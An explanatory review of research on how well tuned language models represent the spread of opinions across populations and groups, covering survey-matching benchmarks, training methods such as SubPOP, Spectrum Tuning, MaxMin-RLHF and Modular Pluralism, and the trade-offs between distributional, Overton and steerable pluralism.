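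They then compared the methods on surveys, asking models to answer as groups such as Democrats or women. The table gives the average total variation distance from the groups' real answers, so lower is better. A uniform guess scored 0.363. The last column gives the scores after rescaling the first-token probabilities with the temperature that best fitted the real answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | Thirty answers in a row | First token | First token, rescaled |
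|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested | not tested |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Writing out answers increased the error by 9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 44% (Opus). Part of this increase is unavoidable noise from drawing only thirty answers. The models are also old, though Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar contrast between estimation and emulation in newer ones.

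GPT-4 did much better when it wrote thirty answers in one reply than when the researchers read its probabilities for a single answer. When writing a list, the model can vary each answer based on the ones it has already written, which it can't see in separate calls. Verbalized Sampling also relies on asking for several answers at once.

On two of the three sets of questions, GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.204, and crowdworkers' guesses of the groups' answers were off by 0.250. A model can describe a group better than people do and still not be a reliable source on it. As Meister and colleagues point out, nobody would base a survey on participants' guesses about what other people think.

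Different models also give very different descriptions. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's favourites soon settled when the researchers repeated the question, but Llama models of different sizes disagreed more with one another than any single model did with itself when its prompt changed. The study had no human answers to compare with, but it still shows that a model can consistently give the same percentages without those percentages being right.

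### Role-played groups as caricatures

When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, the models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read various books. On average, 25% of the simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given title and 13% said "very unlikely", compared with 12% and 33% of real Democrats. Showing the models real Democrats' answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

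*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examines such distortions in free-text answers. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and prompted four models to speak as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to, so the researchers could test whether a model sounded more like a group's members or like outsiders imitating them.

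When asked to speak as members of some groups, models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its actual members. One study asked what it is like to have a given identity in America and compared four models' answers with people's on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect didn't appear when the models judged whether messages were toxic.

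Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, where the words "a blind person" often come from someone writing about blind people. If so, a cue more common in a group's own writing should help. Prompting with names typical of Black Americans, instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought the answers closer to those of real group members. Using names worked less well for white Americans.

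The models also made every group too uniform, giving answers that were less varied than people's on nearly every measure for every question. When the researchers sorted the replies into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three in 100 replies. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4 made it use as many unique words and phrases as people did, but only because its text had become gibberish. Its answers still varied less than people's on the measures of meaning.

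Wang and colleagues blame this flatness on cross-entropy training, which they say rewards the most likely output. But cross-entropy rewards matching the proportions in the text. One of their four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data with moralising replies removed, and it flattened groups too. It had still been through supervised fine-tuning, and the study included no base model. The results therefore show that tuned models flatten groups, but not that next-word prediction is the cause.

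### A single character or lower entropy

The narrow default and the caricatures may both arise because a tuned model plays every role as the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a more general version of this idea. A base model learns to simulate many characters because it is trained to continue text by many kinds of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues consider this a useful way to think about assistants but are unsure how complete it is.

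In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for each role. The roles differed mainly along a direction from fantastical characters, such as ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay near the professional extreme. They could test the base version of only one model. It had nearly the same direction, so tuning seems to have moved that model within an existing range of characters.

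Lu and colleagues also tested how fully the models took on 50 roles close to the assistant. A tuned model told to be a lawyer would typically say it was a language model that could give legal advice. When they shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it became more likely to present itself as the character. Larger shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style. These results support the idea that tuned models often play roles while remaining the assistant, but the study didn't test whether the shift makes a role's opinions more varied or more accurate.

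A simpler explanation is that tuning only lowers entropy, as turning down the temperature would. Lower entropy would also produce caricatures. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. At a temperature of 0.2, those shares become 88% and 12%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 77. We therefore can't use exaggerated differences between groups to decide which explanation is right.

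Temperature offers a better test, because if tuning only reduced entropy, raising the temperature should reverse the effect. In Meister and colleagues' results, rescaling halved GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, well below that of a uniform guess, so much of GPT-4's problem on these questions was excess certainty. Llama 3 70B hardly improved, which seems to count against the explanation that tuning only reduced entropy. But a high enough temperature makes any set of nonzero probabilities uniform, and a uniform guess would have scored 0.363, better than Llama's 0.469 after rescaling. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence, because either the search for the best temperature stopped too early or some options had a recorded probability of zero.

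Binz and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the rival explanation that tuning only lowers entropy. They found that tuning can change a model's most probable answer, which lower entropy alone can't do. But this doesn't prove that a single character is responsible, since training that corrects common human mistakes would have the same effect.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about text written in a voice other than the assistant's. If the narrowing is specific to the assistant character, a tuned model should recover much of its base model's variety when it continues a plain interview transcript with no chat formatting. If tuning has lowered entropy everywhere, its continuations should be as narrow as its chat answers.

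The evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues report that, without chat formatting, tuned models usually continue text much as base models do. For example, when given only a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a computer file. Binz and colleagues' tuned models also predicted people better without chat formatting, but still not as well as their base models.

But the assistant's preferences can affect what other speakers say. In another test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user flips a coin to decide the assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more agreeable task appeared across many versions of the test, but not in the base model. Neither uniformly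 lower entropy nor an assistant character whose preferences affect only its own lines would explain this preference.

A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same interview transcripts, with participants from several groups, and also ask the tuned version the same questions in a chat. It would compare the spread of answers and the most common answer for each group. If the character explanation is right, the tuned model's answers should be close to the base model's in the transcripts but differ from them in the chat. If tuning has changed only entropy, the most common answers should be the same throughout, and a single temperature should restore the base model's share of each answer in both formats.

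## Training on the answers of whole populations

Soft Preference Learning and stance-distribution matching keep a reward but change the rest of the training objective. Developers can also change the data, so that a model learns what share of people give each answer instead of which answer people prefer overall. Opinion polls are an obvious source of this data because pollsters have already asked the questions, weighted the replies and published the results.

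### Fitting a model to survey shares

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP, whose training part has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question they calculated how each of 22 groups of Americans had answered, which gave them about 70,000 sets of answer shares. Each training prompt names a group, such as people living in the South, and asks one lettered question. Training then lowers

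KL(people's shares ‖ model's probabilities for the letters).

Next-word prediction minimises the same kind of divergence, but here the polls supply the proportions directly.

The researchers tested the models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between Llama 2 7B's answers and the groups' real answers. The last row shows the best realistic score, which comes from comparing the survey respondents with random resamples of themselves.

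| Model and training | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no survey training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Base, most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Base, full shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat, no survey training | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Chat, full shares | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training on each group's most common answer barely helped on OpinionQA, although it used the same base model and form of loss as training on the full shares. Suppose a group splits 55–45, and let p be the model's probability for the more popular answer. With the full shares as the target, the loss is −0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.55. With the most common answer as the target, the loss is −log p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. A group that split 95–5 would provide the same training example. This target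 pushes the minority answer toward 0%, below the 12% that RLHF at β = 0.1 would leave it if the reference model gave both answers equal probability.

Suh and colleagues also tried training on 100 copies of each question, with the answers in their real proportions. This gave distances of 0.107 and 0.123, almost as good as training on the full shares. A model can therefore learn the whole distribution from single answers if it is trained with cross-entropy loss and the proportions are right, even though Ziaei found that similar training reduced the spread of models' most probable answers.

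Before survey training, the chat model did far worse than a uniform guess because it put most of its probability on a single answer letter. After training, it did nearly as well as the base model on OpinionQA, but the gap was larger on the General Social Survey. This shows that the chat model could still spread its probability across answers after feedback tuning. But the survey data may have taught it these opinions again, so the improvement doesn't show that it had kept everything the base model had learned.

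A model could also come closer to every group by learning how Americans in general answer, without distinguishing between groups. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's answers for one group with the real answers of other groups. People with similar levels of education give similar answers. The base model's answers didn't follow that pattern, but the trained model's did, even for four levels of education missing from its training data. On average, survey training closed 47% of the gap between the base model and the resampled respondents for the 22 training groups, and 43% for groups it hadn't seen.

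The researchers used Pew's categories to define groups by one trait at a time, and left combinations of traits as an open question. They gave every group the same number of training examples, but the data is still less reliable for small groups, such as Hindus, who made up 0.9% of one survey's respondents. The tests covered only survey questions, so they don't show how this training affects a chat model's ordinary helpfulness.

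### Correcting for small samples

A model that perfectly fits the share of survey respondents who chose each answer also fits the sampling error in those shares. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) therefore ask, in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, whether a fine-tuned model can get closer to the population's true shares than the sample it learned from. If it can't, a researcher who wants to estimate the shares for those same questions might as well use the sample.

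Their method has two stages. The first trains the model to match each subgroup's answer shares, much as SubPOP does. Their loss formula reverses the direction of SubPOP's KL divergence, but a perfect fit would still keep the spread of answers.

The second stage pools information across subgroups. It assumes that changing one trait, such as living in a city instead of the country, shifts people's answers in the same way whatever their other traits are. To measure this shift, the method lines up each subgroup's answers from lowest to highest and compares them at matching points. If the answer 30% of the way up is 4 for rural people and 6 for urban people, the shift at that point is 2. The method pools these shifts across many pairs of subgroups that differ only in that trait. It then applies the pooled shift to one subgroup's predicted answers to create a target for the other, and trains the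 model toward that target. In each pair, only the smaller subgroup's prediction changes, because its data is less reliable.

The researchers drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large European, Chinese and international surveys, and treated the full surveys as the truth. The samples' average Wasserstein distance from the truth was 0.135. Fitting Qwen3 4B to the sample shares, the first stage of the method, reduced the distance to 0.121, and adding the second stage reduced it to 0.106. With Llama 3 8B, the first stage alone gave 0.139, slightly worse than the samples themselves, and the full method gave 0.113. The method needed 53% to 69% less survey data than surveying alone to reach the same accuracy.

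The full method also did better on questions and populations outside its training data, but the gain was smaller for new populations, where a trait may not shift opinions in the same way. A trait's effect can also vary within one population. If education moved Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions on some question, a single pooled shift would be wrong for at least one party. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real traits are often correlated, but their method still worked well on real surveys. The method's advantage mostly disappeared when samples were large enough.

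Here the researchers defined the groups by choosing five or six background questions for each opinion question. They used GPT-5 to pick out candidate questions from the questionnaires, so its selections influenced which differences between people were considered.

### Other topics and other tasks

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examines what else changes when a model learns to match survey shares. Training the small model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 70% of the OpinionQA questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the survey shares from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Applying the best single temperature to the original model reduced the distance only to 0.17, so the training did more than soften the model's answers.

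Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or COVID-19, and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination improved the results. The largest improvements included those from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions. Jo suggests that opinions on these topics are related, which is plausible, but an overconfident model will usually improve on any divisive topic once it learns to spread its answers, even if the topics are unrelated. Repeating the comparison against a temperature-adjusted model would help separate the two explanations.

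The survey training also lowered accuracy and raised entropy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all of the 15 subjects for which Jo shows results. The model had learned to spread its probability over the lettered answers to opinion questions, and it seems to have done the same on questions with only one correct answer. Its free-text replies to eight simple prompts showed no obvious change.

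A second experiment used *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Training on these short answers reduced the model's total variation distance on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67, and its MMLU scores rose. But the model also cut off about a third of its stories early and often told the start of a joke without the punchline. Jo attributes the shorter replies to the model learning from the training data to stop after a few words. Both side effects seem to result more from the narrow format of the training data than from the aim of matching a distribution, though an experiment on one very small model isn't enough to establish this.

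### Spectrum Tuning

A wider mix of tasks might avoid these problems. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected data from more than 40 sources and made it into over 90 tasks in which many answers are valid. Some tasks consist of one person's survey answers or ratings. Others are lists of interchangeable items, such as baby names, or random draws, such as coin flips and playing cards. Training on them works as follows:

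1. Choose a task and write a short description of it, for example "Output a random country in Asia".
2. Shuffle the task's examples. Each has an output and may also have an input, such as a survey question with one person's answer.
3. Join the description and the shuffled examples into a single text, with a marker at the end of each output.
4. Calculate the cross-entropy on the outputs and their end markers only, so the model learns to predict answers but not questions or descriptions.
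5. Update the model and move on to another task, going through the data only once.

The model predicts the first output from the description alone. Shuffling makes every Asian country equally likely to come first, so the best prediction gives them all the same probability. For later outputs, the model can also learn from the examples it has just read. If they are one person's answers to several survey questions, it can predict the next answer better by inferring what sort of person gave them. In about a fifth of the texts, the researchers leave out the description and don't score the first output, because the model would have no way to predict it.

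Before testing the method, the researchers measured how ordinary post-training had affected three released models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a description and some examples and had it predict the next output. Out of 76 comparisons, the tuned versions were significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 and significantly more accurate in 7, even though the tuned versions could use whichever of several prompt formats suited them best. On general benchmarks with one correct answer, the tuned versions used examples at least as well as the base versions in nearly every case. The loss of accuracy was therefore specific to tasks in which a model has to adapt to a particular person or source.

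The researchers then applied Spectrum Tuning to the base versions and tested the tuned models on data from new sources. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

| | Base | Released tuned version | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
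| Prediction penalty, relative to Spectrum Tuning | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |

The first row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance introduced earlier, and covers seven datasets, most of them about how people answer. Spectrum-tuned models were closer to the target than the released tuned versions in all 21 comparisons. They did better than the base models in 10 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. The gain over base models is modest, and on GlobalOpinionQA it appeared for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen.

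The next two rows show how many different correct answers a model gave in 100 attempts. Given only a description, base models rarely produced a valid answer, while the tuned versions kept repeating a few valid ones. Spectrum-tuned models gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct. Given three examples, the base models did nearly as well.

The last row covers multiple-choice tasks that require steering, most of which involve predicting an individual's answers. The three versions were about equally accurate on average, so the large differences in penalty come mainly from differences in confidence. When predicting individuals' World Values Survey answers, for example, the tuned version of Gemma was right 40% of the time, compared with 43% after Spectrum Tuning. But its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with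 less than 1 point after Spectrum Tuning and 1.5 for the base model.

Starting from a released tuned model instead of a base model gave the same average divergence, 0.069, but slightly fewer distinct answers and a somewhat higher prediction penalty. Suitable training could recover most of the lost spread, as with the Llama 2 chat model.

Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models on general benchmarks, but worse than ordinary assistants. Sorensen and colleagues didn't design them for conversation, and the models often ignore instructions such as "in five words". When people judged Gemma's replies to 100 open-ended prompts, the Spectrum-tuned version gave more distinct usable replies than either the base or the released tuned version. On a second set of 100 prompts, it did no better than the base model. The method also doesn't train models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers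 are unsure whether one model can be both a good assistant and good at covering a range of answers, and suggest that developers may need separate models. They tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters.

A model trained with Spectrum Tuning can adapt to a user's description of a person or to some of that person's answers, so it doesn't need a fixed list of groups. The training data still determines which kinds of people the model predicts well.

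### Separate reward models

Matching answer shares works well for surveys, but most post-training data consists of comparisons between long replies. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the comparisons but fits several reward models instead of one, each for a different group of raters. The developer chooses the number of groups. The algorithm then assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The data must include several comparisons from each rater and identify who made them, but no demographic information is needed.

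The language model then learns to maximise

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r_u is group u's reward. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model in that group's favour.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so one reply could satisfy everyone. A single reply often can't satisfy people who disagree about abortion.

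Where preferences conflict, the method protects minorities but doesn't represent them in proportion. Suppose 80% of people want answer A and 20% want B, and each group's reward is 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal model does too, and it would do the same if the minority were only 2%. The result also depends on how the developer sets the groups' rewards relative to each other. Adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards wouldn't change the minority's predicted choices, but the majority would then always count as the worse-off group, and training would push the model toward A.

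The larger experiments used Tulu 2 7B, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When majority users outnumbered minority users by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. GPT-4 also compared the trained models' replies with the original model's on 50 prompts. On average over three pairs of groups, the MaxMin-RLHF models won 57% of the time by either group's standards. Models trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one data won 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With equal numbers of each group, a single reward gave 55% and 53%, so the imbalance in the data caused much of the minority's loss.

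These results show no sign that the majority got less helpful replies, but the tests used few prompts and a model judged the replies. The algorithm also sorted all the simulated users into the correct groups after four rounds. Real raters would be harder to sort because people within a demographic group disagree so much. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a more efficient alternative, describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable and computationally intensive because it has to balance competing objectives, train several reward models and run reinforcement learning.

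### Community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) keeps groups apart by giving each its own language model. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B Instruct on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all, choose the one that best fits a requested perspective, or answer the question once for each comment. In the last case, the system averages the resulting distributions:

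d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the larger model's answer distribution after reading community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population.

On GlobalOpinionQA, this method reduced ChatGPT's average Jensen–Shannon distance from countries' real answers from 0.435 to 0.316. The corresponding base model was closer, at 0.360 before and 0.274 after. Developers can add a community model later without retraining the larger model. Adding one trained on descriptions of Asian cultures reduced the distance for Japan and India by about 5%, and adding one for African cultures reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by about 7%.

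Averaging preserves disagreement between communities but can't restore disagreement within them. Suppose two communities of equal size support a policy by 70–30 and 60–40, so that 65% of people support it overall. If the larger model turns each majority into near certainty, the average shows close to 100% support. Disagreement survives only when the two majorities are on opposite sides.

Suh and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used Modular Pluralism to predict how particular groups answered OpinionQA. It identified a group's most common answer more often than simple prompting did, with an error rate of 56% instead of 73%. But its predicted distributions of answers were much further from the groups' real ones than a uniform guess was, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 compared with 0.178. The researchers suspect that the larger model's overconfidence partly caused this. In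 their test, the larger model chose one comment for the requested group, so they didn't test the weighted average across communities.

The method needs a body of text from each community and an estimate of that community's size, but no survey answers or preference comparisons. Averaging the larger model's answer probabilities also requires access to them. Because the larger model doesn't change, a developer can use the system for contested questions and leave other replies as they were. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every community model has to write a comment before the larger model answers. The larger model's reply may also leave out some of the comments. When it summarised them, its reply reflected only about half.

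The developer's choice of communities affects whom the system represents well. Replacing the models of the six political communities with models of continental cultures made the system worse at predicting American survey answers, while mixing the two sets helped on most other tests. No single community model fully represents people who belong to several communities. The researchers also warn that hateful groups could seek their own community model, so a developer would need grounds for excluding some communities.

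## What representing a divided population requires

Training on survey shares succeeds when a model's answers match those of a population or group. That is only one way to handle disagreement, and a model can be good at it and bad at the others. Sorensen and colleagues define three:

- Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 70% of Canadians favour a policy, so do 70% of the model's replies.
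- Overton pluralism means that the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully takes up a stated perspective, such as a moral theory, a culture or a political outlook.

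The survey distances in earlier sections measure how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of a population or group, but they can't show whether a single reply covers several views.

### A thousand users

Suppose 70% of the public holds view A and 30% holds view B, and 1,000 people who divide the same way each ask a model about the issue once. The table shows what they would read, on average, from four models. The first picks each reply at random, with a 70% chance of view A and a 30% chance of view B, and has no information about who is asking. Each user tells the last model which view they hold.

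| Model | Read only A | Read only B | Read both | Find their own view | Find the opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the public | 700 | 300 | 0 | 580 | 420 |
| Collapsed to the majority | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| Presents both views | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Follows each user's stated view | 700 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The collapsed model agrees with more users than the matching model does. If a share p of users holds the majority view, the collapsed model agrees with p of them and the matching model with p² + (1 − p)², which is smaller unless the majority is unanimous. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with whoever is asking therefore pushes it away from the public's shares. But the matching model still presents B to 300 users, 210 of whom hold A and would never have seen B in the collapsed model's replies.

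The matching and steered models produce the same totals of A and B but assign them to different people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example of how large the resulting errors can be. In two groups of equal size, 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option, and a model reverses these percentages. Its overall split of 50–50 is correct, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

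Steering also helps only users who state their views. If 400 of the 1,000 users do so, in the same 70–30 proportion, and the rest get the majority's answer, 180 of the 300 people who hold B still read only A.

### Variety within an answer

If a model presents both views in every reply, its replies will all be alike. A test that compares separate replies would then record a collapse in diversity, even though every user has read both views. This is a serious objection to the worry that tuning reduces diversity, and *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found evidence for it in Llama 2 7B.

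They put 434 short questions on disputed topics to the base and chat versions, drew five replies to each question, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies said yes or no. The chat model shifted strongly toward "both", so a single reply more often included opposing views, but its five replies to a question varied less in stance. Its replies were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37 for the base model.

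Lake and colleagues compared the chat model's replies to 50 open-ended questions with five base-model replies to each, to find out what the chat model had left out. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base reply was and how much of its content the chat reply covered. The base replies with the most content missing from the chat reply tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from removing poor content and combining the rest into one answer. A base model also gave more "both" answers and became more consistent when its prompt included a few example exchanges, so this behaviour doesn't require further training.

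The stance results come from one pair of small models, and a blunt or clumsy reply could score low on helpfulness while still expressing a view that the chat model omits. Answering "both" isn't always better, either. One question asked whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The argument applies to an assistant answering an open question at length, so it doesn't explain the survey results, in which models had to pick an option or speak as a single respondent.

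Only people can judge whether such answers cover what they think. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of 60 contested questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and treated each group as one viewpoint. They counted a model as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4 out of 5 ("mostly represented").

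The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on the average question. Covering one viewpoint every time would have scored 16.9%, which implies roughly six viewpoints per question. The models therefore did little better than an answer that fully represented two viewpoints, which would have scored about 34%. On gun control, for example, participants held six views, and about two-thirds of participants either wanted stricter laws or held a mixed position. An answer that represented only those two views would cover a third of the viewpoints.

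Combining the eight models would help, but coverage would be only 69% even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of them represented it.

When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, average coverage was 48%. Always covering only the largest viewpoint would have scored 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The researchers suspect that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes the threshold harder to reach. People may also not feel "mostly represented" by an answer that gives their view one paragraph among several. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with the benchmark's automated version, in which a judge model predicts the ratings. The paper replaces the judge's original instructions, which have it assess whether the whole response represents a single user's view, because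 they may disadvantage answers with several perspectives.

A bland centrist answer can avoid offending either party and still leave out most of what people believe. On the 15 questions that another project had used to measure political slant, models with better coverage of people's views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so this pattern could easily be chance.

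The study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage. Lake and colleagues may well be right that tuned answers contain more views than a base model's short replies, but the coverage scores show that an answer of "both" still leaves out many of the views people hold.

Mundada and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke real online discussions into separate claims and measured how many of them a model's reply covered. Replies covered systematically fewer claims when the prompt revealed the user's belief. Someone who mentions supporting A in passing might therefore see fewer of the claims in favor of B, without having asked for a one-sided answer.

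### When the model has to pick one

Many replies have no room for several views, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism needs long answers. A headline, a score out of ten or a yes-or-no reply can express only one position, and an agent acting for its user also has to choose one. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A report can describe the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and leaving them alone, but a plan submitted to the council can include only one of these options.

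When a choice affects only the user, it is usually best to ask. Suppose an agent orders dinner for 1,000 people, 700 of whom want meat and 300 of whom don't. Asking each person suits all 1,000, and ordering meat for everyone suits 700. Matching the population by handing out 700 meals with meat and 300 without at random is the worst of the three policies. The total order is exactly right, but only about 580 people get the meal they want, 490 of those who want meat and 90 of those who don't.

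A concentrated output can, however, be appropriate for collective decisions that bind other people. If 70% of the public would remove a certain kind of post and 30% would leave it up, a moderation system that matched these shares would treat identical posts differently by chance. Removing all of them is at least consistent, and it is what a majority vote would decide. People in the minority still need a say in the rule and a way to appeal, and a model can't provide either by occasionally ruling in their favour.

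### Should an assistant match a population?

Some uses plainly require a model to reproduce the disagreements in a population. A simulated electorate or a trial run of a survey is useless if everyone in it agrees, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for such work. It is harder to decide whether a general assistant should also reproduce those disagreements.

One argument for matching is that it avoids shifting the population's opinions toward one side. Suppose a tenth of users adopt whatever view they read each time they consult the model. With the collapsed model in the earlier example, support for B falls from 30% to 27% after one round and to about 10% after ten. With the matching model, it stays at 30% on average, because in each round 21 of the 1,000 users move from A to B and 21 move the other way. Following each user's stated view would also leave the shares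 unchanged, but nobody would meet an opposing argument. With a model that presents both sides, the outcome depends on which arguments people find convincing. Real persuasion is far less mechanical, but the example shows why a lean that hardly matters when few people consult an adviser matters more when millions do.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues more broadly for keeping rare outputs, because unusual cases often carry the most information, rare events can have large consequences, and the views least common in training text often belong to already marginalized people. These reasons support keeping rare views available, but they don't show that a model should express each view in proportion to its share of the population. A model that did so would still omit a view held by 2% of people from 98% of its replies. Rios-Sialer also argues that diversity has meaning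 only relative to a context, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

Matching requires a similar decision about whose opinions to match. In Durmus and colleagues' survey data, Russians were about twice as likely as Americans to put a strong economy above a good democracy. A model can't match both with one set of answers. It could match the opinions of each user's country, but countries are divided too, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer respondents for each estimate. Groups also overlap, so a developer can't recover the public's answers by simply averaging those of women, Catholics and people under 30. Pollsters have also never asked about most of what people ask an assistant.

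A model that matches public opinion would also repeat common beliefs that are false or harmful. If 30% of the public believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, the model would tell 300 of every 1,000 users that it is. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. However, their definition counts an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular falsehood could qualify unless the developer also judges the evidence. They allow developers to impose such restrictions, but a developer who does so is no longer just reflecting the public.

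It is odd for a user to be shown one of two views by chance, even when both are reasonable. A person making a medical decision does not benefit when somebody else gets the opposite advice. Someone who asked the matching model the same question twice would get contradictory answers 42% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control.

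Santurkar and colleagues presented their representativeness score as a way to understand models and warned against blindly optimising it. A developer who trained an assistant to raise the score would get a better match but accept all the problems above.

Presenting several views avoids the lottery but risks false balance, where a fringe position gets the same space as a well-supported one. To prevent this, Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A reply such as "About 70% of people favour A, mainly because of its cost" would also give every user the information that a matching model spreads across 1,000 replies. Tuned models are better at stating shares than at reproducing them across repeated replies, but their estimates are still rough. An error as large as Claude Opus 4.6's average in Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests would turn a 70–30 split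 into about 84–16 or 56–44, so current poll results would be safer where they exist. Public support is also a poor guide to the truth, so on factual questions the reply should report the evidence instead.

### Side effects of steering

Letting users choose a perspective respects their views without requiring a developer to decide which population the model should represent. But someone must still decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "conservative" can lead the model to produce the caricatures described in earlier sections.

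Steering a model by users' groups rather than their stated opinions can reproduce the collapse to a single opinion that it is meant to fix. If most people in every group hold A and the model gives each group its most common answer, all 1,000 users read A. The same problem can arise with the community models of Modular Pluralism.

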